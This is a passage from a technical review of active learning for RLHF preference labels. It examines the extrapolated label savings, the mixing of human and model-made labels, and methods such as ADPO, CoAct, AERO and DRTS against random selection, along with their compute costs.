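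$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ is the value of $n$ at which the curve predicts a tie with the supervised model. The exponent $b$ controls how fast the shortfall, $1-w$, shrinks as $n$ grows.

The size of the gain depends mainly on the ratio of the two exponents. Write $a_0$ and $b_0$ for offline RLHF and $a_1$ and $b_1$ for the exploring algorithm. The two win rates are equal when

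$$\left(\frac{n_0}{a_0}\right)^{b_0} = \left(\frac{n_1}{a_1}\right)^{b_1}$$

Solving for the number of offline labels $n_0$ and dividing by $n_1$ gives the gain:

$$G(n_1) = \frac{n_0}{n_1} = \frac{a_0}{a_1^{\,k}}\; n_1^{\,k-1}, \qquad k = \frac{b_1}{b_0}$$

The gain thus grows in proportion to $n_1^{k-1}$. Going from 20,000 labels to a million multiplies $n_1$ by 50, and the gain must rise 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000. So $50^{k-1} = 100$, and $k = 1 + \log 100/\log 50 = 2.18$. The exploring algorithm's exponent must be about 2.2 times the offline one. If the gain at 20,000 labels is somewhat above 10, the required ratio is a little lower.

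Small errors in that ratio have large effects. The table starts from a gain of 10 at 20,000 labels.

| Ratio of exponents | Gain at 1 million labels | Offline labels needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 million |
| 1.5 | 71 | 71 million |
| 1.8 | 229 | 229 million |
| 2.0 | 500 | 500 million |
| 2.18 | 1,000 | 1 billion |

These cases are hard to tell apart. Suppose ten times as many labels cut the offline shortfall by 21% ($b_0 = 0.1$). For a thousandfold gain, the same increase must cut the exploring algorithm's shortfall by 39%. If it actually cuts that shortfall by 34%, the gain is only about 230-fold.

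Offline RLHF with all 200,000 prompts only matched the level the exploring algorithm reached with 20,000 labels, so any gain much above tenfold depends on extending the offline curve beyond its data. The projection extends it by a factor of 5,000, to a billion labels. Collecting that many to check the projection would cost $2.58 billion, at $2.58 per label.

Theoretical results on the ratio are mixed. In the linear models described earlier, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ under both random selection and optimal design, which would make the ratio 1 and the gain constant. But if the labels in offline RLHF never cover the kind of response that the best policy produces, its win rate may stop rising, and no number of offline labels could match the exploring algorithm. The gain would then be infinite, although the difference in quality might be small. The fitted formula rules this out because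 it lets both methods approach a win rate of 1. The projection could therefore be wrong in either direction.

The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the work, likewise accepts that the method saves labels with this simulated rater. But it notes that the thousandfold figure is extrapolated and might not hold for human raters, other prompts or stronger models.

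No independent group appears to have published a replication. Asghari and colleagues write that they don't intend to give enough detail for one, and both their prompts and their simulated rater are internal to Google. Other researchers could still test how fast the gain grows, using public models and few labels. If the gain is 10 at 20,000 labels and grows fast enough to reach 1,000 at a million, then by the same formula it is only 4.4 at 10,000 labels, and the two methods are equal at about 2,800. A large advantage at 3,000 labels would suggest that the gain grows more slowly than the projection requires.

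## Experiments that divide labels between people and models

SEA got about 30% of its policy's training labels free from its own ensemble. The designs in this section go further, paying for a human label only where a model is unsure or a person is likely to judge better, and letting a model label the rest. They therefore also train on comparisons that an ordinary selection rule would discard.

### What a model's label is worth

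Prices for model-made labels are rough estimates. *The Economics of Alignment*, a personal blog post, prices a human-labelled pair at $0.30 to $0.67 and claims an elevenfold saving, which would put a model's label at about $0.03 to $0.06. Metavert's *RLHF vs Constitutional AI* gives more than $1 for a human label and less than $0.01 for a model's. Lambert writes that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although academic studies find that synthetic preference data performs comparably.

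People and models also make different kinds of mistakes. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning describes human data as high-noise and low-bias, and synthetic preference data as low-noise and high-bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias. If people pick the better response 70% of the time and err independently, the majority of 101 labels on similar comparisons is almost certainly right. If a model always picks the longer response, all 101 of its labels are wrong when the shorter one is better.

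Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, give a formula for mixing the two sources. Suppose a model's labels are wrong with probability $\epsilon$, whatever the comparison. Then $N_h$ clean labels and $N_m$ model-made ones together carry as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N_h + (1-2\epsilon)^2 N_m$$

clean labels. If a quarter of the model's labels are wrong, each is worth a quarter of a clean one. This is a ceiling, which only close pairs reach. For a pair whose better response wins 95% of the time, the same error rate leaves a label worth 6% of a clean one. (The theorem built on this formula treats the ceiling as a guarantee.)

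The case for paying people to label rests on errors that aren't random, because by the formula alone developers would use only model-made labels. A dollar buys 0.39 human labels at the earlier estimate of $2.58 each, or 100 model-made labels at a cent each. Those 100 are worth 25 clean labels at best, and 6 on the lopsided pairs.

### Asking only about close pairs

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) starts from a contextual dueling bandit with linear scores, where the learner can choose not to request a label. For each prompt, the paper's algorithm, APPO, draws one response at random and finds the response that could plausibly beat it by the largest margin. If the standard error of that comparison is below a threshold $\Gamma$, the learner shows both responses without requesting a label. Otherwise, it replaces the second response with one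 from its current policy, requests a label and updates.

The guarantee depends on $\Delta$, the smallest nonzero shortfall between any response and the best response to the same prompt. Ji and colleagues set $\Gamma$ low enough that the shortfall in a round without a label must be less than $\Delta$. No response has a shortfall between zero and $\Delta$, so the learner picked a best response and the round adds no regret. In every other round the standard error exceeds $\Gamma$, which in $d$ dimensions can happen only about $d/\Gamma^2$ times. Since $\Gamma$ is of order $\Delta/\sqrt{d}$, the learner requests at most order $d^2/\Delta^2$ labels. Its regret is at most of order $d^2/\Delta$, again up to logarithmic factors. Neither bound grows with the number of prompts.

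With 100 features and a smallest shortfall of 0.1, $d^2/\Delta^2$ is a million. With a shortfall of 0.01 it is 100 million, and in language many responses are almost as good as the best one. The learner also needs to know $\Delta$ in advance. Ji and colleagues suggest searching over possible values, but every trial would use labels.

They acknowledge that the analysis doesn't cover ADPO, their version for language models. ADPO trains a policy with DPO and compares the two responses' implicit scores. If the scores differ by less than 1.5, so that the policy gives neither response more than an 82% chance, ADPO buys a label. Otherwise it treats the policy's own favourite as the winner. Researchers call this a *pseudo-label*. (The paper's formula prints the two cases the wrong way round, but its text and results fit this description.)

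ADPO replaces APPO's standard error with the score gap, so it selects pairs with close scores, including paraphrases that no rater could choose between, whereas APPO selects comparisons that its existing labels haven't covered. ADPO's rule is also the opposite of the margin rule of Muldrew and colleagues, which selects the pairs on which the policy is most confident.

Ji and colleagues tested ADPO on a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, using about 62,000 comparisons. They describe the labels as human, but the dataset appears to be UltraFeedback, whose labels came from a model. The table shows scores on TruthfulQA (a test of resistance to common falsehoods) and grade-school maths, along with the average over six benchmarks.

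| Training | Labels bought | TruthfulQA | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 40.4 | 27.9 | 57.3 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 48.4 | 20.4 | 58.1 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.3 | 24,000 | 47.6 | 24.4 | 58.6 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 45.5 | 28.5 | 59.0 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.8 | 43,000 | 43.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 41.4 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
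| DPO | 62,000 | 41.9 | 29.7 | 58.7 |

In the abstract for ICML 2026, Ji and colleagues claim that ADPO matches DPO with about half the labels. DPO also needs only about half, since stopping it at 35,700 labels lowered its average score by less than 0.1 points. ADPO's small lead comes entirely from TruthfulQA, and DPO is 0.3 points ahead on the average of the other five benchmarks. None of the six benchmarks measures what raters prefer.

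ADPO's improvement evidently came from its pseudo-labels, not from choosing close pairs. In a further test without pseudo-labels, ADPO averaged at most 58.5 after collecting 38,000 to 43,000 labels, slightly less than DPO reached with 35,700 labels on comparisons in no particular order.

### Confident mistakes

The main objection to these designs is that raters never see the model's confident mistakes, which may have lowered accuracy in the maths column. At the lowest threshold, the policy labelled about three quarters of the comparisons itself, and its maths accuracy fell from 27.9% to 20.4%. Ji and colleagues blame overfitting and unstable training for the weak results on some benchmarks. But accuracy fell steadily as the share of pseudo-labels rose, as one would expect if the policy were learning from its own errors.

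A pseudo-label can't correct the policy because it always matches the policy's own prediction. Suppose the policy gives one response an 82% chance of winning, and this is exactly right. Training on raters' labels leaves that prediction unchanged on average, but training on a pseudo-label raises it every time. If the policy's confidence comes from a bias toward long responses, training on pseudo-labels strengthens the bias. The score gap on similar pairs then widens, which makes those pairs even less likely to be sent to a rater.

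Xu and colleagues try to catch such mistakes with CoAct, a method that spends half its labelling budget on answers the model is confident about. They tested it on maths and physics problems. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. A solution with the most common final answer becomes the preferred response, and one with the rarest becomes the rejected one. The model counts as confident if at least four of the eight solutions to a maths problem, or five to a physics problem, share the most common answer.

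CoAct collects 300 labels in each round. Half go to the problems whose solutions agree least. The other half go to confident answers on unfamiliar problems, which are those whose internal representations are far from those of any problem the model is known to have solved. If a label shows that a pair is in the wrong order, CoAct reverses it. The remaining confident pairs keep the model's own labels. The model also writes new problems, using verified successes as examples, and labels those itself.

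In the fourth round with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, 83 to 87% of the confident pairs that CoAct flagged were wrong, compared with about 10 to 19% of all the pairs the model had constructed. Confident mistakes are common enough to matter, and unfamiliarity predicts them well. But reversing a wrong pair helps only if the rarer answer is better, and both answers may be wrong.

After four rounds, Llama 3 solved 43.6% of grade-school maths problems with CoAct, 39.4% with the best alternative selection rule and 34.6% with random selection. Across two models and three datasets, CoAct leads the strongest alternative by 0.3 to 4.8 points in Xu and colleagues' results table, although they claim a lead of 4 to 8 points. The physics test has only 156 problems, so CoAct's 1.1-point lead there with Llama 3 is a difference of fewer than two problems. Their version of Muldrew's margin rule reverses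 the original by picking the least certain pairs.

As with ADPO, the model's own free labels contributed more than the choice of which labels to buy. Without either the model's own labels or the new problems, CoAct solved 36.4% of the grade-school problems, better than random selection but worse than the other three selection rules. A model's own labels do harm if the model is weak. On competition maths, where Llama 3 started at 4.6%, CoAct reached 8.5% after one round while every alternative exceeded 11%, though CoAct overtook them in the third round.

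Xu and colleagues present CoAct as collaboration between people and AI, but GPT-5 supplied the requested labels, using the correct answers as a reference. The check, which counts final answers across eight replies, may be harder to apply to preferences because replies to a request for advice, for example, have no final answer.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

A learner can also judge its confidence by whether several reward models agree. *AERO* does this for whole prompts. The policy writes 20 responses to a prompt, and each member of an ensemble votes for its favourite. The *vote entropy* measures how split the members are:

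$$VE(x) = -\sum_j \hat p_j \log \hat p_j$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the share of votes for response $j$ and the logarithm is natural. If ten members split 5–5 between two responses, the vote entropy is 0.693. A 9–1 split gives 0.325, and a unanimous vote gives 0. The actual ensemble has 20 members. Prompts with high vote entropy go to the rater, and the ensemble labels the others.

AERO sets the cutoff afresh for each batch of 128 prompts. It tries every way of dividing the sorted scores into a low and a high group and chooses the one that maximises

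$$w_0 w_1 (u_0-u_1)^2$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the two groups' shares of the batch and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their average scores. For scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0, the best division falls between 0.2 and 0.9. The developer has no threshold to tune, but the method also has no fixed budget. A batch in which the members agree on nearly everything still has a high group, and AERO still buys labels for it. On average it sent 46% of prompts to the rater on general instructions and 32% on Reddit summaries.

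Vote entropy can also be high when a prompt's two best responses are paraphrases, because the members may split evenly over a choice that doesn't matter. To guard against this, AERO filters out pairs with an average entropy above 0.6, the entropy of a 71% prediction. These are pairs for which the typical member's prediction is close to even. An untrained ensemble may also predict close to 50% out of ignorance, so AERO buys a label for every prompt in the first eight batches, 1,024 in all, before turning on the filter and the routing. The filter reduced the number of training pairs by about 5.5% and slightly raised the win rate.

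The policy trains on both bought labels and the ensemble's own labels, while the ensemble trains only on bought ones. If the ensemble also trained on its own labels, its members would grow more confident and more alike without any new evidence. The vote entropy would fall, and AERO would stop buying labels for the prompts on which the members had learned the same mistake from one another's labels.

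*AERO* compares the method with SEA, its closest competitor, and with online DPO on random pairs. The table gives the number of labels bought and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Model | AERO | SEA | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 27,300 labels, 11.7% | 45,300 labels, 11.5% | 64,000 labels, 8.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 31,500 labels, 15.3% | 45,300 labels, 14.2% | 64,000 labels, 12.9% |
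| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 18,300 labels, 44.4% | 27,300 labels, 44.4% | 38,400 labels, 40.5% |

AERO is 1.4 to 1.7 times as data-efficient as SEA if their win rates are treated as equal. On the smallest model, though, SEA had already reached a 10.8% win rate with 27,300 labels, so the saving there depends on a difference of one percentage point. The 8-billion-parameter runs used a single random seed, and on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the final policy was not clearly better than the model it started from.

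In these experiments, the labels meant to represent human judgments came from a reward model, which was also the rater in SEA's own tests. On the smallest model, AERO used 36,700 fewer of these labels than online DPO. If people had supplied them at $2.58 each, those extra labels would have cost about $95,000. The extra computation was about 31 GPU-hours per run.

*AERO* isolates the value of choosing which labels to collect. When the researchers picked the same share of prompts at random to send to the rater, performance across the range of label budgets was worse in all three paired runs. The adaptive cutoff mattered less, since a fixed share of 46% worked almost as well. In a single run, sending only the most disputed 15% of prompts to the rater gave a win rate of 66.2% with 10,400 labels, compared with about 64% for the adaptive version with 27,300. The reward model that supplied the labels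 was also the judge in that test, so the reduction in labels might not carry over to a different judge.

Agreement within the ensemble doesn't guarantee that its labels are right. The researchers audited 6,381 labels for the pairs on which the ensemble was most confident, from prompts on which its members mostly agreed. Only 76.4% matched the expensive rater's choice. At that rate, a full run on the smallest model would train the policy on about 7,800 wrong labels. All 20 members are small networks on one shared language model, so a bias in what that model represents can mislead them all at once without making their votes disagree.

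### Predicting where a person helps

The designs so far rely on the learner's own confidence. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI instead asked which kinds of comparison benefit from a human label. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 comparisons that both people and GPT-4 labelled. The researchers trained reward models on different mixtures of the two sets of labels and scored each model on RewardBench.

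A regression then predicts that score from the mixture, using counts such as how many comparisons with long prompts or with similar responses went to people. It includes squared terms, so the predicted benefit of sending people more comparisons of one kind can level off or reverse. To label a new dataset, a developer generates many possible divisions between people and the model, predicts the score of each and uses the best. This takes far less computation than training a reward model on every division.

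On MultiPref, a mixture of human and model labels, about 37% of them human, scored higher than human labels alone. Miranda reports similar patterns on other datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex instructions. Miranda suggests this is because simple comparisons don't need a person, and very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the model.

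This approach can send a comparison to a person even when GPT-4 is confident about it, if people tend to judge that kind of comparison better. GPT-4 is also separate from the model being trained, so its labels can add information that the model's own pseudo-labels can't. But the regression uses RewardBench to measure whose labels are better, so if the benchmark shares a bias with GPT-4, the regression will overrate GPT-4's labels. Beating an all-human dataset also doesn't show that the 37% of labels that came from people were worth buying, because GPT-4's labels alone might beat it too.

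A developer can check for shared biases by paying people to label a random sample of the comparisons that a model has labelled. The pairs that CoAct flags won't work for this, because it picks them for being suspicious. If the model's error rate is like AERO's, 300 random labels would estimate it to within about 5 percentage points and cost $774. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so a model that matches a person's choice 73% of the time may be as good as a second person. The overall error rate can also hide a bias. If the shorter response is better in a fifth of comparisons, a model that mislabels 80% of those and 5% of the rest has an overall error rate of only 20%.

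## Head-to-head tests against random selection

Most of the savings described so far come from papers that introduced the winning method. The researchers chose the models, candidate pool and settings, and had an incentive to tune their own rule carefully. Experiments that compare many rules under the same conditions, or test a rule someone else proposed, better indicate what a developer would gain by replacing random selection. Only a few such experiments exist, and their results conflict.

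### Nine rules and thirty models

The largest comparison is in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, ICML 2026). Thirty open models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answered about 61,000 prompts. For each prompt, a rule picked two of the thirty responses. A large Qwen model then scored both for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the higher average became the preferred one. After every 64 prompts, an ensemble of 20 small networks learned from the new labels, and its scores guided the next choices.

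Each rule produced its own dataset, which the researchers used to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and a separate reward model. They graded the DPO models on public tests of maths, instruction following, truthfulness and chat, rather than with the judge that had supplied the labels. This removes one weakness of the earlier experiments.

Five of the nine rules use the ensemble. Suppose a prompt has four responses. A and B have estimated scores of 3.0 and 2.8, each with an uncertainty of 0.2. C and D have scores of 0.2 and −0.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.8.

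- *Double Thompson sampling* compares A with B, because only those two could plausibly be best. *MaxMinLCB*, which picks the response with the best worst-case odds and its most dangerous rival, also compares A with B.
- *InfoMax* compares C with D, because C's chance of winning could be anywhere from 29% to 91%.
- *DeltaUCB* compares A with D, the pair with the highest plausible chance of a win. *Double reversed Thompson sampling* (DRTS) usually does the same. It draws one set of plausible scores to find the best response and another to find the worst.

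Melikidze and colleagues introduced DeltaUCB and DRTS, so this isn't a neutral test of those two. The other four rules ignore the ensemble. In the table, the quality gap is the difference between the average scores, from 1 to 5, that the judge gave winners and losers. The gains are relative to the starting model, which averaged 0.506 on the four public tests and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2, the test for reward models.

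| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Quality gap | Gain after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.5 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Best of four against another of the four | 4 | 0.9 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Random selection | 2 | 1.0 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Large Qwen model against a small one | 0 | 1.6 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
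| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.6 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.8 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Best against worst of all thirty | 30 | 3.3 | +0.111 | +0.318 |

After DPO, all three standard bandit rules did worse than random selection by more than 0.008, the difference the researchers treat as significant. For reward models, where the threshold is 0.02, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB were again clearly worse than random selection. InfoMax was better by 0.019, just short of the threshold.

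The gains after DPO follow the quality gap closely up to about 1.6 and then level off. Taking the best and worst of all thirty responses gained +0.111 without any estimate of uncertainty, so the ensemble mainly reduces the number of judgements needed. With human raters, finding the best and worst of thirty responses would take at least 43 comparisons per prompt, even if the raters were perfectly consistent, and would cost at least $111 at the earlier estimate of $2.58 per label, whereas DRTS needs one comparison. The ensemble's average scores alone might be enough to get this saving, but none of the nine rules tests this by picking the responses with the highest and lowest average.

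With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results after DPO than 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the bandit rules, a data efficiency gain of at least 6 to 12 times. Gains this large are easier to reach when adding random pairs no longer helps much. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that language models converge quickly at this stage and that too much data can make them worse. The reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the original UltraFeedback dataset, the source of the prompts.

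After DPO, the advantage over random selection held up on three other sets of up to 272,000 prompts each, and when the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds. The average gains in those repeats were slightly smaller, at +0.114 for DRTS and +0.101 for DeltaUCB. The reward models in the repeats averaged +0.277 for DRTS and +0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the +0.278 for random selection. The repeats may have used settings tuned for DPO, but the lead in reward modelling is evidently fragile.

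Much of the advantage also depends on DPO. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the training with IPO and SimPO, which learn from the same pairs but use different losses. Under SimPO, random selection gained 0.166 and DRTS gained 0.181, a difference of about one standard deviation between runs. Under IPO, the gains were 0.123 and 0.158. So a developer who already had all the random pairs would have gained more by switching from DPO to SimPO than by switching to any selection rule, though most of that improvement was on the chat benchmark. The gap-seeking rules still got close to their best results with far fewer pairs. InfoMax did badly under both losses, and under IPO its model's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 76% to almost zero.

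The label counts also exclude the preferences already used to train the reward model that supplies the small networks' input. A developer in a specialised field with no good reward model yet would probably need more labels before the ensemble could recognise a large gap.

### Pairs that need no label

The rule with the highest gain after DPO used no labels. It always treated the response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters as better than the response from one with 0.6 billion. The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that the difference between two responses can improve a model even if neither is better than what the model already writes.

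Geng and colleagues counted the bold section headings in responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which averaged 5.9 per response. Training the model to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Training it to prefer two headings to three lowered the average to 1.1, and training it on pairs with three headings each left the average at 6.1. DPO evidently moved the model in the direction of the difference between the paired responses, far past both of them. This makes a clear difference within a pair useful, but it also means that DPO will exaggerate whatever consistently separates preferred responses from rejected ones.

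The hypothesis also held in a more realistic test. Geng and colleagues took the starting model for Tülu 3, an openly trained 8-billion-parameter model, and trained it to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The trained model matched Tülu 3 on eleven benchmarks, although Tülu 3's developers had used much larger models to write responses and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements to rank them. The chosen responses had to be roughly as good as the starting model's own. Above that level, the size of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses mattered most.

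*ActiveUltraFeedback* provides a similar comparison. Winners under the fixed Qwen rule were about as good as under random selection (average scores of 4.55 and 4.52), but losers were worse (2.92 against 3.56), and the gain after DPO was three times as large. Under double Thompson sampling, winners scored 4.86, but the gain was half that of random selection because the losers were nearly as good as the winners. The worse losers may not explain the fixed rule's whole advantage, because it also always contrasts the same two models, and training on a 32-billion-parameter model's responses can improve an 8-billion-parameter model considerably.

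The same pairs produced by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. If the larger model's response beats the smaller model's in every training pair, a reward model can do well by recognising the larger model's style, which doesn't help it judge other responses.

Labels on pairs with a large gap carry little information, so the gap-seeking rules may save labels by finding good training pairs. DPO might do almost as well on those pairs if the ensemble's own predictions replaced the purchased labels. The experiment doesn't include that control, but it would be worth running because ADPO improved mainly through the policy's own pseudo-labels.

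### A rule that lost to random selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat*, whose title sums up its result, tested a version of Muldrew and colleagues' margin rule with the entropy filter. The researchers used online DPO to train four models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on their own responses. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, with 10,000 examples each. Several reward models and three versions of GPT-5 served in turn as the judge, and each judge also graded the policies it had helped train.

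The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a GPT-5 judge preferred the trained policy to its starting point, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Task | Policy | Judge | Random selection | Margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 ± 2.9 | 78.5 ± 5.2 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 |
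| Harmlessness | Gemma, 2 billion | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 ± 2.2 | 65.1 ± 3.1 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GPT-5-nano | 53.4 ± 1.3 | 49.1 ± 1.5 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GPT-5-mini | 58.1 ± 2.7 | 51.6 ± 1.4 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GPT-5 | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 |

Random selection was ahead every time, and on the instruction task the margin rule hardly improved on the starting model. The results were more mixed with reward models as judges. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, policy and judge. The researchers suggest that a model with strong pretraining needs little steering, and that its own responses are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn well from random pairs.

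The margin rule's one apparent advantage was stability. The researchers also measured the policies on seven general benchmarks, and some runs collapsed even as their win rates rose. In one run, a Gemma policy trained for harmlessness returned an empty response to all 16 test prompts, and the judge still preferred it more than 70% of the time. With random selection, the Gemma model lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy under one harmlessness judge and 12.4 under another, while with the margin rule it stayed within half a point of its starting accuracy.

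Individual runs varied widely around these averages. A mean loss of 9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9 is consistent with one run out of three losing nearly 30 points. Large losses were not limited to Gemma, and they sometimes occurred under the margin rule. Average losses exceeded five points in seven of the 27 combinations under random selection and in three under the margin rule. With one judge, the Llama model lost 9.4 points on instructions under the margin rule but improved under random selection. With three runs per combination, these results are weak evidence that the rule makes training safer.

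The researchers tested only one active method, which doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty, so the result doesn't apply to ensembles. They also note that they used only two sources of prompts and no models above 7 billion parameters. Still, Liu and colleagues had earlier found that the margin rule did no better than random pairs with their largest model, so two groups have now failed to reproduce its advantage in online training.

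### Weak estimates of uncertainty

An ensemble can also fail to beat random selection if its members are too alike. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) made several copies of a 417-million-parameter language model, gave each a new random last layer and trained each on a different random half of the labels, which were human choices from the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues. They chose each of 4,096 labels from 16 random comparisons, and tried choosing by closest pair, Thompson sampling and largest variance across the ensemble. None of the three did significantly better than random selection.

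To find out why, they trained a reward model on all the human data and sampled labels from its predicted probabilities. This gave them the correct probability for every comparison, so they could check whether the ensemble disagreed most where its predictions were most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect estimate and 0 a useless one. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so they accurately reflected how often it would be right overall, but its disagreement was a poor guide to which comparisons it was getting wrong.

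Gleave and Irving suspect that fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model leaves them too similar to disagree usefully. If so, there is a trade-off, because staying close to the pretrained model also allows a reward model to learn from so few labels. They add that testing on a fixed pool may underestimate the benefit of active learning, because new pairs could be more informative than any of the recorded ones. Melo and colleagues later did save labels on this dataset, but only after adding a diversity term to their disagreement rule.

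Outside language, the way uncertainty is estimated makes a measurable difference. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) trained tiny reward models, with two layers of 64 units, to judge the movements of simulated robots. Each model received eight initial labels and then up to 60 more. A program supplied the labels, some of them deliberately wrong. Zhou and Biyik combined five ways of estimating uncertainty with one selection rule, which has the same formula as BALD, and compared each with random selection over 12 tasks and 12 seeds. The table shows the difference in area under the learning curve between each method and random selection.

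| Estimate of uncertainty | Active minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling of last-layer weights | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Kalman filter, the paper's own method | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection was significantly better for three of the five methods. Dropout's failure is relevant to the noisy results of Mehta and colleagues, whose rule for language models relies on it. The Kalman filter, which tracks a bell-shaped distribution over a simplified set of the network's weights, had the best learning curve but gained almost nothing from active selection. With active selection it beat the active ensemble by 0.05, so with random selection it must still have been about 0.04 ahead of that ensemble, which suggests that learning more from each label helped more than choosing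 the labels did.

Zhou and Biyik then used the actively trained reward models to train policies for the simulated robots, and all five methods produced policies that performed about equally well. This suggests that a better reward model doesn't always lead to a better policy. These results don't transfer directly to language, where a reward model starts with a great deal of knowledge from pretraining and a developer collects thousands of labels.

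### What selection costs in computation

A selection rule that saves labels can still waste money if it takes too much computation. *Random Is Hard to Beat* reports that a full cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took about 20 times as long with the margin rule as with random selection (181 seconds versus 9 seconds on one GPU). Most of the difference comes from generating and scoring extra candidates.

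Whether that matters depends on the price of a label. Let $c$ be the cost of a labelled pair under random selection and $s$ the extra computation per pair. A rule with a data efficiency gain of $G$ saves money if

$$G > 1 + \frac{s}{c}$$

If a GPU costs $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost 14 cents. Even if a cycle produced only one label, $s/c$ would be about 0.06 at $2.58 per label, so a 6% saving in labels would pay for the extra computation. A cycle probably covers a batch of labels, which would make the extra cost per label smaller. The factor of 20 would therefore be a poor reason for a developer with human raters to reject the margin rule, and the rule's failure to save any labels would be a better one.

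The computation used to select pairs matters more when a model supplies the labels. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generating all thirty responses to every prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, judging them all took another 600, and training and running the ensemble took 32. Random selection needs only two responses per prompt, which would take about 40 hours to generate and 40 to judge. DRTS needs all thirty responses but judges only two, so it would take 672 hours, including the ensemble. That is 8.4 times as much computation per labelled pair, which a 6- to 12-fold gain in data efficiency would roughly offset. With human raters, the same computation would add about 3 cents to each $2.58 label.

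Melikidze and colleagues also tested a version of DRTS that needs less compute. With only the five largest and five smallest models as candidates, it gained 0.090, compared with 0.112 for the full pool in the same test.

### Why the results conflict

The same kind of rule can do well in one study and badly in another. Double Thompson sampling was the best rule in the experiment with Gemini Nano, but did worse than random selection in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Picking the pair with the most variable predictions worked well in the online algorithm of Asghari and colleagues, but InfoMax, a very similar rule, cut the gain from DPO by two thirds.

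The tenfold saving at Google DeepMind includes the benefit of online training, whereas the studies in this section change only the selection rule. This difference in baselines explains only part of the conflict, because SEA also beat random pairs in online training.

The candidates explain more. When Melikidze and colleagues limited the pool to the fifteen largest models, DRTS gained only +0.017, compared with +0.112 for all thirty. Strong models write responses of similar quality, so there was no large gap to find. A policy's own responses probably resemble that narrow pool, which would help explain why the margin rule achieved so little in online DPO. (They didn't run random selection on the narrow pool, so the test doesn't show whether DRTS would still have been the better choice there.)

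The varied pool also explains InfoMax's poor results. The small models' responses were sometimes good but often bad, so the ensemble was least certain about them and InfoMax kept choosing them. Its winning responses scored only 3.67, lower than the average response under random selection, so DPO trained the policy to prefer one mediocre response to another. This is much less likely when the candidates come from a single improving policy, as they did at Google DeepMind.

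Poor uncertainty estimates can explain Gleave and Irving's null result, but not the spread of results in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. There, InfoMax scored far below random selection and DRTS far above it, although both used the same kind of ensemble. How the two methods used the estimates mattered more than the quality of the estimates.

The studies also tested reward models on different tasks. In the Gemini Nano experiment, the reward model had to pick the best of 100 responses from one language model, and double Thompson sampling collects labels on the responses that are likely to be the best. RewardBench 2 covers a wider range, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. A reward model trained only on close comparisons between excellent responses could easily fail to identify a bad one.

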